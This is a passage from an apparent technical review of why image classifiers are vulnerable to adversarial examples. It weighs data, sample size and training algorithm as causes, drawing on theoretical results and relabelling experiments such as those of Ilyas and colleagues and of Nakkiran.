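The failures so far came from where training ends, so another quick method could succeed. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues asked whether every quick method might fail in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019). They list four possible reasons why known classifiers are fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The last two reasons both count towards the algorithm shortfall, but the shortfall could be removed only if the right algorithm is still undiscovered.

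A small change to Prach and Lampert's hypercube family shows how computation can be the obstacle. In the original family, a tiny coordinate reveals the label, while the robust rule φ labels the corners of the hypercube arbitrarily. Suppose instead that φ is a pseudorandom function, a fast procedure that uses a secret key and whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

With a key of 128 bits there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. A wrong key agrees with each training label about half the time, so after 150 examples the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is about 2¹²⁸⁻¹⁵⁰, or one in four million. The sample therefore almost certainly identifies the robust rule, and anyone who knows the key can classify quickly and robustly by rounding the coordinates. But trying all the keys at 10¹⁸ per second would take about ten trillion years. If the function is secure, no method is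 much faster, so every practical learner does little better than guessing once the attacker has erased the tiny coordinate, even though it can easily be accurate without an attack.

In this example *A*\* is 1 and 150 examples are enough, so the loss comes entirely from the algorithm, not from the distribution or the sample. Even so, no programmer could avoid it. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of tasks, if robust classifiers exist then a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate distributions. That logarithm is 128 bits for the secret key and 2^(*d*−1) bits for an arbitrary φ, which is why Prach and Lampert's family needs so much more data.

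Bubeck and colleagues' own construction hides a direction instead of a key. The inputs look like a Gaussian cloud from every direction except the secret one, along which the two classes occupy alternating bands. A classifier built using that direction can tell the bands apart under attack. An added coordinate lets a simple linear classifier reach high accuracy, but small perturbations defeat that classifier. They prove, without a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient learner can find a robust classifier if it uses the data only through approximate averages. Many standard methods use data this way, including gradient descent with limited precision. In a companion paper from 2018, Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn dropped the restriction to averages and assumed instead that factoring large numbers is hard.

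Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, add the possibility that robust classifiers may exist but all be too slow to use. They construct such tasks from functions that are hard to compute on typical inputs. They also construct tasks where a fast classifier withstands large perturbations but nobody can learn one efficiently. One version assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

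Another version assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, a learner sees random bit strings, each with a noisy label for whether the bits at certain secret positions contain an odd number of ones, and must find those positions. In the task built on this problem, an efficient algorithm can learn to generate new labelled examples from the right distribution, but robust learning is still infeasible. Generated images raised robust accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10, but this task shows that a good generator does not always help.

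Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that any task in which efficient robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn can be used to construct a one-way function. So either robust learning is feasible or cryptographers gain a new source of hard problems, which is the "win-win" in the paper's title.

One objection to these constructions is that the labels of photographs don't depend on a secret key. In all of the constructions, the robust signal looks like noise to an efficient learner, whereas people can easily see the robust features of a photograph, such as the outline of a horse, and networks can partly learn them. People also classify most attacked images correctly, which makes it unlikely that every robust classifier for photographs is too slow to use, but does not prove that one can be learned efficiently from 50,000 images.

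Experience with adversarial training supports the same conclusion. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily with better data, larger networks and more computation, whereas in the constructions a learner without the secret key would stay near chance however much these improved. Like photographs, the constructions contain a fragile cue that gives high accuracy without the robust rule. They prove that computation can be a separate cause of vulnerability, but no direct evidence shows that it is the cause in image classifiers.

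### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

A learner also fails if its model cannot represent a robust classifier. In an extreme case on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that a very small network became an accurate classifier with ordinary training but gave every image the same label after adversarial training.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a general lower limit on size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest factor by which the score can change relative to the input. Suppose a model with *p* parameters fits *n* noisy training labels in *d* dimensions, with an average squared error at least ε below the noise level. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

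$$L\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model needs only about *n* parameters to fit *n* labels, but about *nd* to fit them smoothly, which is as many numbers as it takes to store *n* training inputs of dimension *d*.

The law has three assumptions. First, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that a function with Lipschitz constant *L* stays within about *L*/√*d* of its average for most inputs. Gaussian inputs with typical length 1 have this property, and the law also allows mixtures of such Gaussians. Second, the labels must contain some noise, so that a model that fits them closely must also fit the noise. Third, the parameters must have a limited size and the model's output must change gradually with them, because otherwise a single parameter could store the whole training set in its digits.

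The formula comes from comparing two quantities. To get ε below the noise level, a function's values must follow the noise in the labels to a degree on the order of ε. A smooth function varies by only about *L*/√*d* across the inputs, so the probability that one fixed function follows the noise this well by luck is about

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{nd\,\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\right),$$

up to constants. A model with *p* parameters contains roughly e^*p* distinguishable functions, again up to logarithms. One of them can be expected to succeed only if *p* is at least about *nd*ε²/*L*², which rearranges to the law.

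CIFAR-10 has *n* = 50,000 and *d* = 3,072, so *nd* is about 154 million. Taking ε and the hidden constants as 1 gives:

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 6 million | 5.1 |
| 154 million | 1 |
| 316 million | 0.7 |

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study used networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, so a Lipschitz constant near 1 requires networks towards the upper end of that range.

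But a network can resist the usual attacks with a Lipschitz constant *L* well above 1. If the scores at the training inputs are +1 and −1, no perturbation shorter than 1/*L* can change a label. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically vary by about a quarter of their range, so one unit of length in the law corresponds to about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, in pixel values. RobustBench's Euclidean limit of 0.5 is then 0.036 units, so *L* can be as large as 28, which requires only about 200,000 parameters. Perturbations that change each pixel value by up to 8/255 have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, and resisting every perturbation up to that length requires about 2.4 million parameters.

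These figures are rough because photographs do not satisfy isoperimetry in 3,072 dimensions. If we use Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 dimensions, *nd* falls from 154 million to 1.4 million. Both calculations suggest that the law permits even the smallest networks in the scaling study to fit their 50,000 original photographs robustly. Larger networks may still be more robust on new images for other reasons.

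A smooth fit to the training data is also different from astuteness on the distribution. In the worked example with 10% wrong labels, a classifier whose only parameter is its threshold reaches the best possible astuteness, 0.81. The law does not apply to this classifier because it does not fit the noise. A large model can also fit its training data smoothly and robustly but still fail on many new inputs, as Prach and Lampert's networks did on CIFAR-10.

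A network's size also does not determine which solution training finds. The theorems on clustered data hold for any number of neurons, and Frei and colleagues point out that even a network with far more parameters than it needs can end up fragile because of the implicit bias of training.

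## Experiments that hold two causes fixed and vary the third

The theorems on clustered data could blame gradient descent because theorists knew everything else about the problem. The data allowed a robust classifier, and nearest neighbours found one from the same examples. To repeat this with images, one needs a distribution whose best possible classifier can be computed, plenty of examples for the same algorithm, and a different algorithm to run on the same examples. The possible outcomes point to different causes:

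| Best classifier | What changes | Result | Cause indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Nothing | Every classifier is fragile | Distribution |
| Robust | More examples, same algorithm | Robustness rises towards the best possible | Sample |
| Robust | More examples, same algorithm | Robustness stays low | Algorithm |
| Robust | Another algorithm, same examples | Robustness rises | Algorithm, since the sample was large enough |
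| Robust | Another algorithm, same examples | Every algorithm tried stays fragile | Undecided between sample and algorithm |

"Best" in the table means *r*-optimal, and *r*-optimal classifiers are hard to compute. The Bayes-optimal classifier is easier to compute, and *A*\* is at least as high as its astuteness, so it can be used instead if it is robust. If it is fragile, the *r*-optimal classifier may still be robust.

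### Images with a computable optimum

Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, came closest to carrying out this plan. They described each class of images by a mixture of factor analysers, which is a collection of thin, flat Gaussian clouds. An image from one cloud has the form

$$x=\mu+Az+\eta,$$

where μ is the centre of the cloud, *z* is a short list of standard normal numbers, the columns of *A* are the directions in which the cloud extends, and η is slight noise in every pixel. Many such clouds together can follow a curved surface. The clouds extended in ten directions for faces and six for handwritten digits.

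They fitted one mixture to each class of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling celebrities, then drew new images from the mixtures. This gave 12 datasets of faces and three of digits, each with two classes. The new images are somewhat blurred but recognisable and varied. The density of each class is known exactly, so the Bayes-optimal classifier just compares the two densities at the input. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every dataset. Most image generators do not allow this calculation, which is why *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) uses the same kind of model for MNIST.

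### When the optimum is robust

Richardson and Weiss prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust if the clouds of both classes have the same variances, the clouds within a class are well separated, and the pixel noise is very small. If *d* is the smallest distance between a flat surface of one class and a flat surface of the other, then as the noise goes to zero, almost every input withstands any perturbation shorter than *d*/2. In this limit, the classifier picks the class with the nearest surface. An input lies almost on its own surface and at least *d* from those of the other class, and a perturbation changes each distance by no more than its own length.

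The result does not depend on the number of pixels. To demonstrate this, Richardson and Weiss made two classes from noisy copies of two photographs of faces, each with 49,152 values. An attacker had to change the face visibly to fool the optimal classifier, but small changes fooled a convolutional network trained on the same data.

Unequal variances have the opposite effect. If one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other class varies in every direction, almost every input from the first class lies very close to the optimal boundary.

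A two-dimensional example shows both cases. The + inputs lie around height 1 and the − inputs around height −1, and both classes have a horizontal standard deviation of 1. If both also have a vertical standard deviation of 0.01, the optimal boundary is the horizontal line at height 0, about 1 away from every input. If the vertical standard deviation of the − class is 1 instead, a − input is far more likely than a + input at height 1.05, so the Bayes-optimal classifier labels inputs + only in a narrow strip between heights of about 0.96 and 1.04. Moving a + input up or down by 0.04 takes it out of the strip.

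The example shows that the optimal classifier can be fragile even when the data allow a much more robust one, so Richardson and Weiss go too far in treating a fragile optimum as a sign that the data are to blame. The Bayes-optimal classifier has an accuracy of 99.8% and, for perturbations of up to 0.3, an astuteness of 48%. Widening the strip to 0.33 on either side of height 1 lowers accuracy to 98.1% and raises astuteness to about 96%. The distribution shortfall is therefore only about 4%, and most of the fragility comes from gaining the last two points of accuracy.

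The experiments used two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, every cloud has the same small noise. In the asymmetric version, each class also has one very noisy cloud near the average of all the images. The experiments measured how far, in Euclidean distance, an attacker had to move an image to change the optimal classifier's answer. For smiling faces, the average was 3.1 on the symmetric data and 0.8 on the asymmetric data. For the digits 0 and 6, it was 3.0 and 0.5. Face images changed by less than 1.5 on average look almost the same as the originals, while changes of about 3 are plainly visible.

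### What the learners found

The symmetric datasets rule out the distribution as the cause, since the most accurate classifier is also robust. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network on each of them, along with two kinds of support vector machine. A linear support vector machine places a flat boundary as far as possible from the training points. The other kind uses a radial kernel, which gives it the score

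$$s(x)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}.$$

Training chooses the weights α*ᵢ* and the constant *b*. As in the robust kernel classifiers among the local methods, the influence of a training example falls very quickly with distance. Five of the datasets show the range of the results:

| Dataset | Optimum | Network | Linear machine | Radial-kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
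| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

Richardson and Weiss call the network fragile on all 15 datasets, which is clearly right for the faces. But on the digits 4 and 5, the network reaches 70% of the optimal distance, about the same as the radial-kernel machine on smiling faces.

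They increased the number of training images to a million, drawing new ones from the mixtures during training, and found no significant improvement in robustness. Wider, deeper and longer-trained networks were no more robust. According to the table of outcomes, the learning algorithm is the likely cause when the optimal classifier is robust, more data does not help, and another algorithm produces a robust classifier, as happened here.

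They also tried adversarial training with TRADES. Only one of the settings they tried gave a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than the optimal classifier and the radial-kernel machine. On these data a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy, so the loss came either from this form of adversarial training itself or from too few examples.

The same ranking appeared on real images. On five face-labelling tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the radial-kernel machine was the hardest to fool, while the network and the linear machine were fragile. Nobody can compute the optimum for these images, so these tests compare the algorithms but don't show how robust a classifier could be.

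### Objections to the experiment

The figures for the radial-kernel machine depend on how good the attack was. Richardson and Weiss attacked the network with a well-known strong method, and the kernel machines with a simpler one that takes fixed steps along the gradient. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so a perfect attack would always succeed. Yet the radial-kernel machine's accuracy under attack was between 4% and 26% across the 15 datasets. On the eyeglasses dataset, it labelled every unaltered image correctly, and 22% of the images correctly after the attack. The kernel's gradient almost vanishes far from the training images, which can leave such an attack with no direction to follow.

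The averages exclude images on which the attack failed. Even a successful attack may not find the nearest adversarial example, so the measured distances may be too large. Yang and colleagues calculated exact distances for nearest-neighbour classifiers and found that a simple attack overstated them by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would reduce the machine's 2.23 on smiling faces to about 0.97, hardly better than the network's 0.86. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of the experiments with the stronger attack and got similar distances, which makes an error that large less likely. The optimal classifier's distance can be checked without an attack. Images in the male and female dataset lie 6.2 on average from the nearest surface of the other class, and half of that, 3.1, is close to the measured 3.3.

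The radial-kernel machine's robustness also came with lower accuracy. On the symmetric faces, its accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%, while the network's was at least 98%. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the machine's accuracy was on average 7% lower than the network's. Richardson and Weiss made its kernel as narrow as they could without losing much accuracy, and a wide kernel would have made it behave like the fragile linear machine. On real images, the network and the radial-kernel machine might therefore represent different points on a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On the symmetric datasets, no such trade-off is necessary, because the optimal classifier is both accurate and robust.

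The limit *L* might still be higher than the value reached with a million examples. But where more data helped robust training on CIFAR-10, every doubling of the data gave a visible gain, whereas here none did. The flat curve also agrees with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, in which gradient flow finds fragile solutions even with very large samples. Richardson and Weiss report this test only for ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training on a million images would have closed the gap.

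The hardest objection to answer is that the mixtures give every cloud the same faint noise and leave out most fine detail. Prach and Lampert found, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, that fine detail predicts the label very well in real photographs. The most accurate classifier for real photographs may therefore be fragile even though the one for the blurred images is robust. Networks trained on the synthetic faces lost only about five points of accuracy when tested on real faces, which shows that the synthetic classes resemble the real ones but not that the most accurate classifier for real faces is robust.

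### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the fine detail at the centre of their explanation. They changed the data and kept the training method. A feature, in their terms, is any function *f* that turns an input into a number. For two classes with labels *y* = ±1, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

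$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le r} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition. One example is the average of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
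2. For each training image, pick a target class and perturb the image by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Give the perturbed image the target class as its label.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

A perturbed picture of a dog may carry the label "cat", though people still see a dog. With target classes picked at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. It could not have learned to do this if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

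With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from robust features, because a small perturbation can strengthen them slightly. Ilyas and colleagues ruled this out by always using the next class in the list as the target. The features people can see in the images then predict the wrong class, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, accuracy fell to 5.8%. On larger photographs in nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

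They also built a training set with the non-robust features filtered out. For each training image *x*, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal values for it as for *x*, just before its final layer. The result keeps the features that the robust network uses, while any others come from the unrelated image and so do not predict the label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. The accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test images, with Euclidean limits on the attack, were:

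| Training images | Training | No attack | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Filtered with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Filtered with a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability results directly from networks' sensitivity to features that generalise well. The relabelled images are strong evidence that such features exist and that ordinary attacks alter them. They also count against the idea that all adversarial examples come from overfitting, since quirks of one training set would not help a network classify new images.

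The filtered images are weaker evidence that the data are the cause. The filtering relied on robust features found by adversarial training, so the experiment puts the result of a better algorithm into the data. Filtering also does not change *A*\* for the original photographs.

The robustness gained this way is limited too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that little of it remained under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. For changes of up to 3/255, ordinary training gave 42.2% robust accuracy with filtered images and 3.7% with the original images. At 8/255, ordinary training on filtered images gave only 2.0%, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues then filtered the images again, using the network trained on filtered images. The results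 looked like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that this network relied on fragile features that the first filtering had failed to remove.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples involve no predictive feature at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by attacking one network *f* while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting points, on the right answer. With *t* for the target class and *y* for the true one, the attack minimises

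$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

With perturbations of size 8/255, the new attack fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as a standard attack. But the standard attack also led a freshly trained network to predict the target class 52.1% of the time, while the new attack did so only 0.8% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, always using the next class in the list as the target. A network trained on images from the standard attack labelled 23.7% of the original test images correctly. A network trained on images from the special attack labelled only 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class. This second network had learned what the images visibly show, but with the wrong labels. The same network can therefore have both kinds of adversarial example near the same image, and the attack method determines which kind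 one finds.

A second construction removes fragile features from the data. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost every test image. This failure is like that of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on noisy labels. Stopping training after one pass through the same images gave a robust network.

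Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and say they never meant to blame the dataset alone. They argue that removing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile features. They add that a feature's presence in the data does not mean every model will learn it.

### Tests of the two kinds since 2019

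Fragile features also appear outside everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment, with random targets, on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on perturbed, relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue samples in nine classes and 81.62% on chest X-rays in two. Both results are far above chance, but with random targets the networks may have learned from robust features that the perturbations slightly strengthened.

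Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 use features that other networks share. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting point, and compared the four networks' average output before and after the attack. If that average changes by less than a tenth of the typical difference between images of the two classes, we can count the adversarial example as a bug of the attacked network. With perturbations limited to 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks were bugs. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual 8/255. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, the attacked network returned to the original label for 86% of deliberately constructed bugs, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time.

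They also changed the algorithm while keeping the data fixed. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters, rather than its inputs, change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Sharpness-aware minimisation thus mainly removed bugs, while adversarial training also made the features more robust.

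The weakness of this measurement is that a flaw shared by all five networks need not come from the data, because the networks also share an architecture and a training method. In the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, the implicit bias of training causes a single perturbation to fool every network that gradient flow can reach. Only the relabelling experiment links the perturbations to the true classes of new images.

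Li, Wang and colleagues varied the training method much more. They used supervised networks to build datasets of robust and non-robust features, then trained on them with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They measured how useful each learned representation was by training a simple classifier on it. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy of the original images under every method, while non-robust features gave only 31% under the worst method. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The result may partly reflect the use of supervised networks to build the datasets, since these would favour features that suit supervised learning. Either way, the usefulness of a non-robust feature depends on the training method as well as the data.

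Another explanation attributes the fragility to how a network stores its features. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere. If three concepts' directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, raising two of them by 1 each lowers the reading for the third by 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows in synthetic tasks that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and that networks trained on similar data develop similar interference. Attacks could then transfer between networks without altering a predictive feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one of the causes. Superposition does not by itself explain why relabelled images teach a new network about real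 classes.

Fine detail can also mislead a network when nobody attacks it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0%, and the robust one alone on 4.3%. Blurring away the fine detail corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of the photographs that only the robust network got right. Some recovery was bound to happen, since the ordinary network had misclassified all of these photographs to begin with. But when they transplanted the fine detail of these photographs into others, the others received the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The harm came from a combination of detail, surrounding image and network, so they attribute it to the model and the data together.

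### Why a fragile feature fits none of the three causes

The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature and many weak ones, shows the difficulty in numbers. The astuteness of a linear classifier depends on both the data and the training:

| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features | below 1% | 95% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

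Only one of the four combinations is fragile, and either deleting the weak features or changing the training removes the fragility. The filtered images of Ilyas and colleagues correspond to moving down the first column, which deletes the weak features. The radial-kernel machines of Richardson and Weiss correspond to moving across the top row, which changes the training. Both results can hold for the same data, although the two papers use "feature" and "bug" as if they were rival answers.

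The symmetric faces contain fragile features even though the optimal classifier for them is robust. The linear machine labelled every smiling or unsmiling face correctly, yet a change of about 0.58 was enough to reverse its score. Under the definition Ilyas and colleagues use, that score is a useful, non-robust feature at any radius above that. They also give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces one that relies on a fragile feature instead.

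We learn little about a distribution from the presence of non-robust features, because by this definition every distribution has them. Nakkiran points out that one can take any robust feature and change its values only at inputs that the distribution never produces. The altered feature is just as predictive and can be made arbitrarily fragile. The important question is whether a learner tends to use such features.

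The formula for the three shortfalls attributes nearly all of the loss in the top left cell to the algorithm. But ignoring a fragile feature can leave a hard problem. In Prach and Lampert's hypercube family, the remaining rule takes far more examples to learn, so the loss comes from having too few examples. If the remaining features do not fully determine the label, the loss comes from the distribution, like the unrecoverable 5% in Tsipras and colleagues' example.

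Separating the three causes for real images would require knowing how well the best learner could do without the fragile features. On the tissue samples, Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. Some of those 12 points may depend on details that any small perturbation can erase, some may be recoverable with more images, and some with a better training method.
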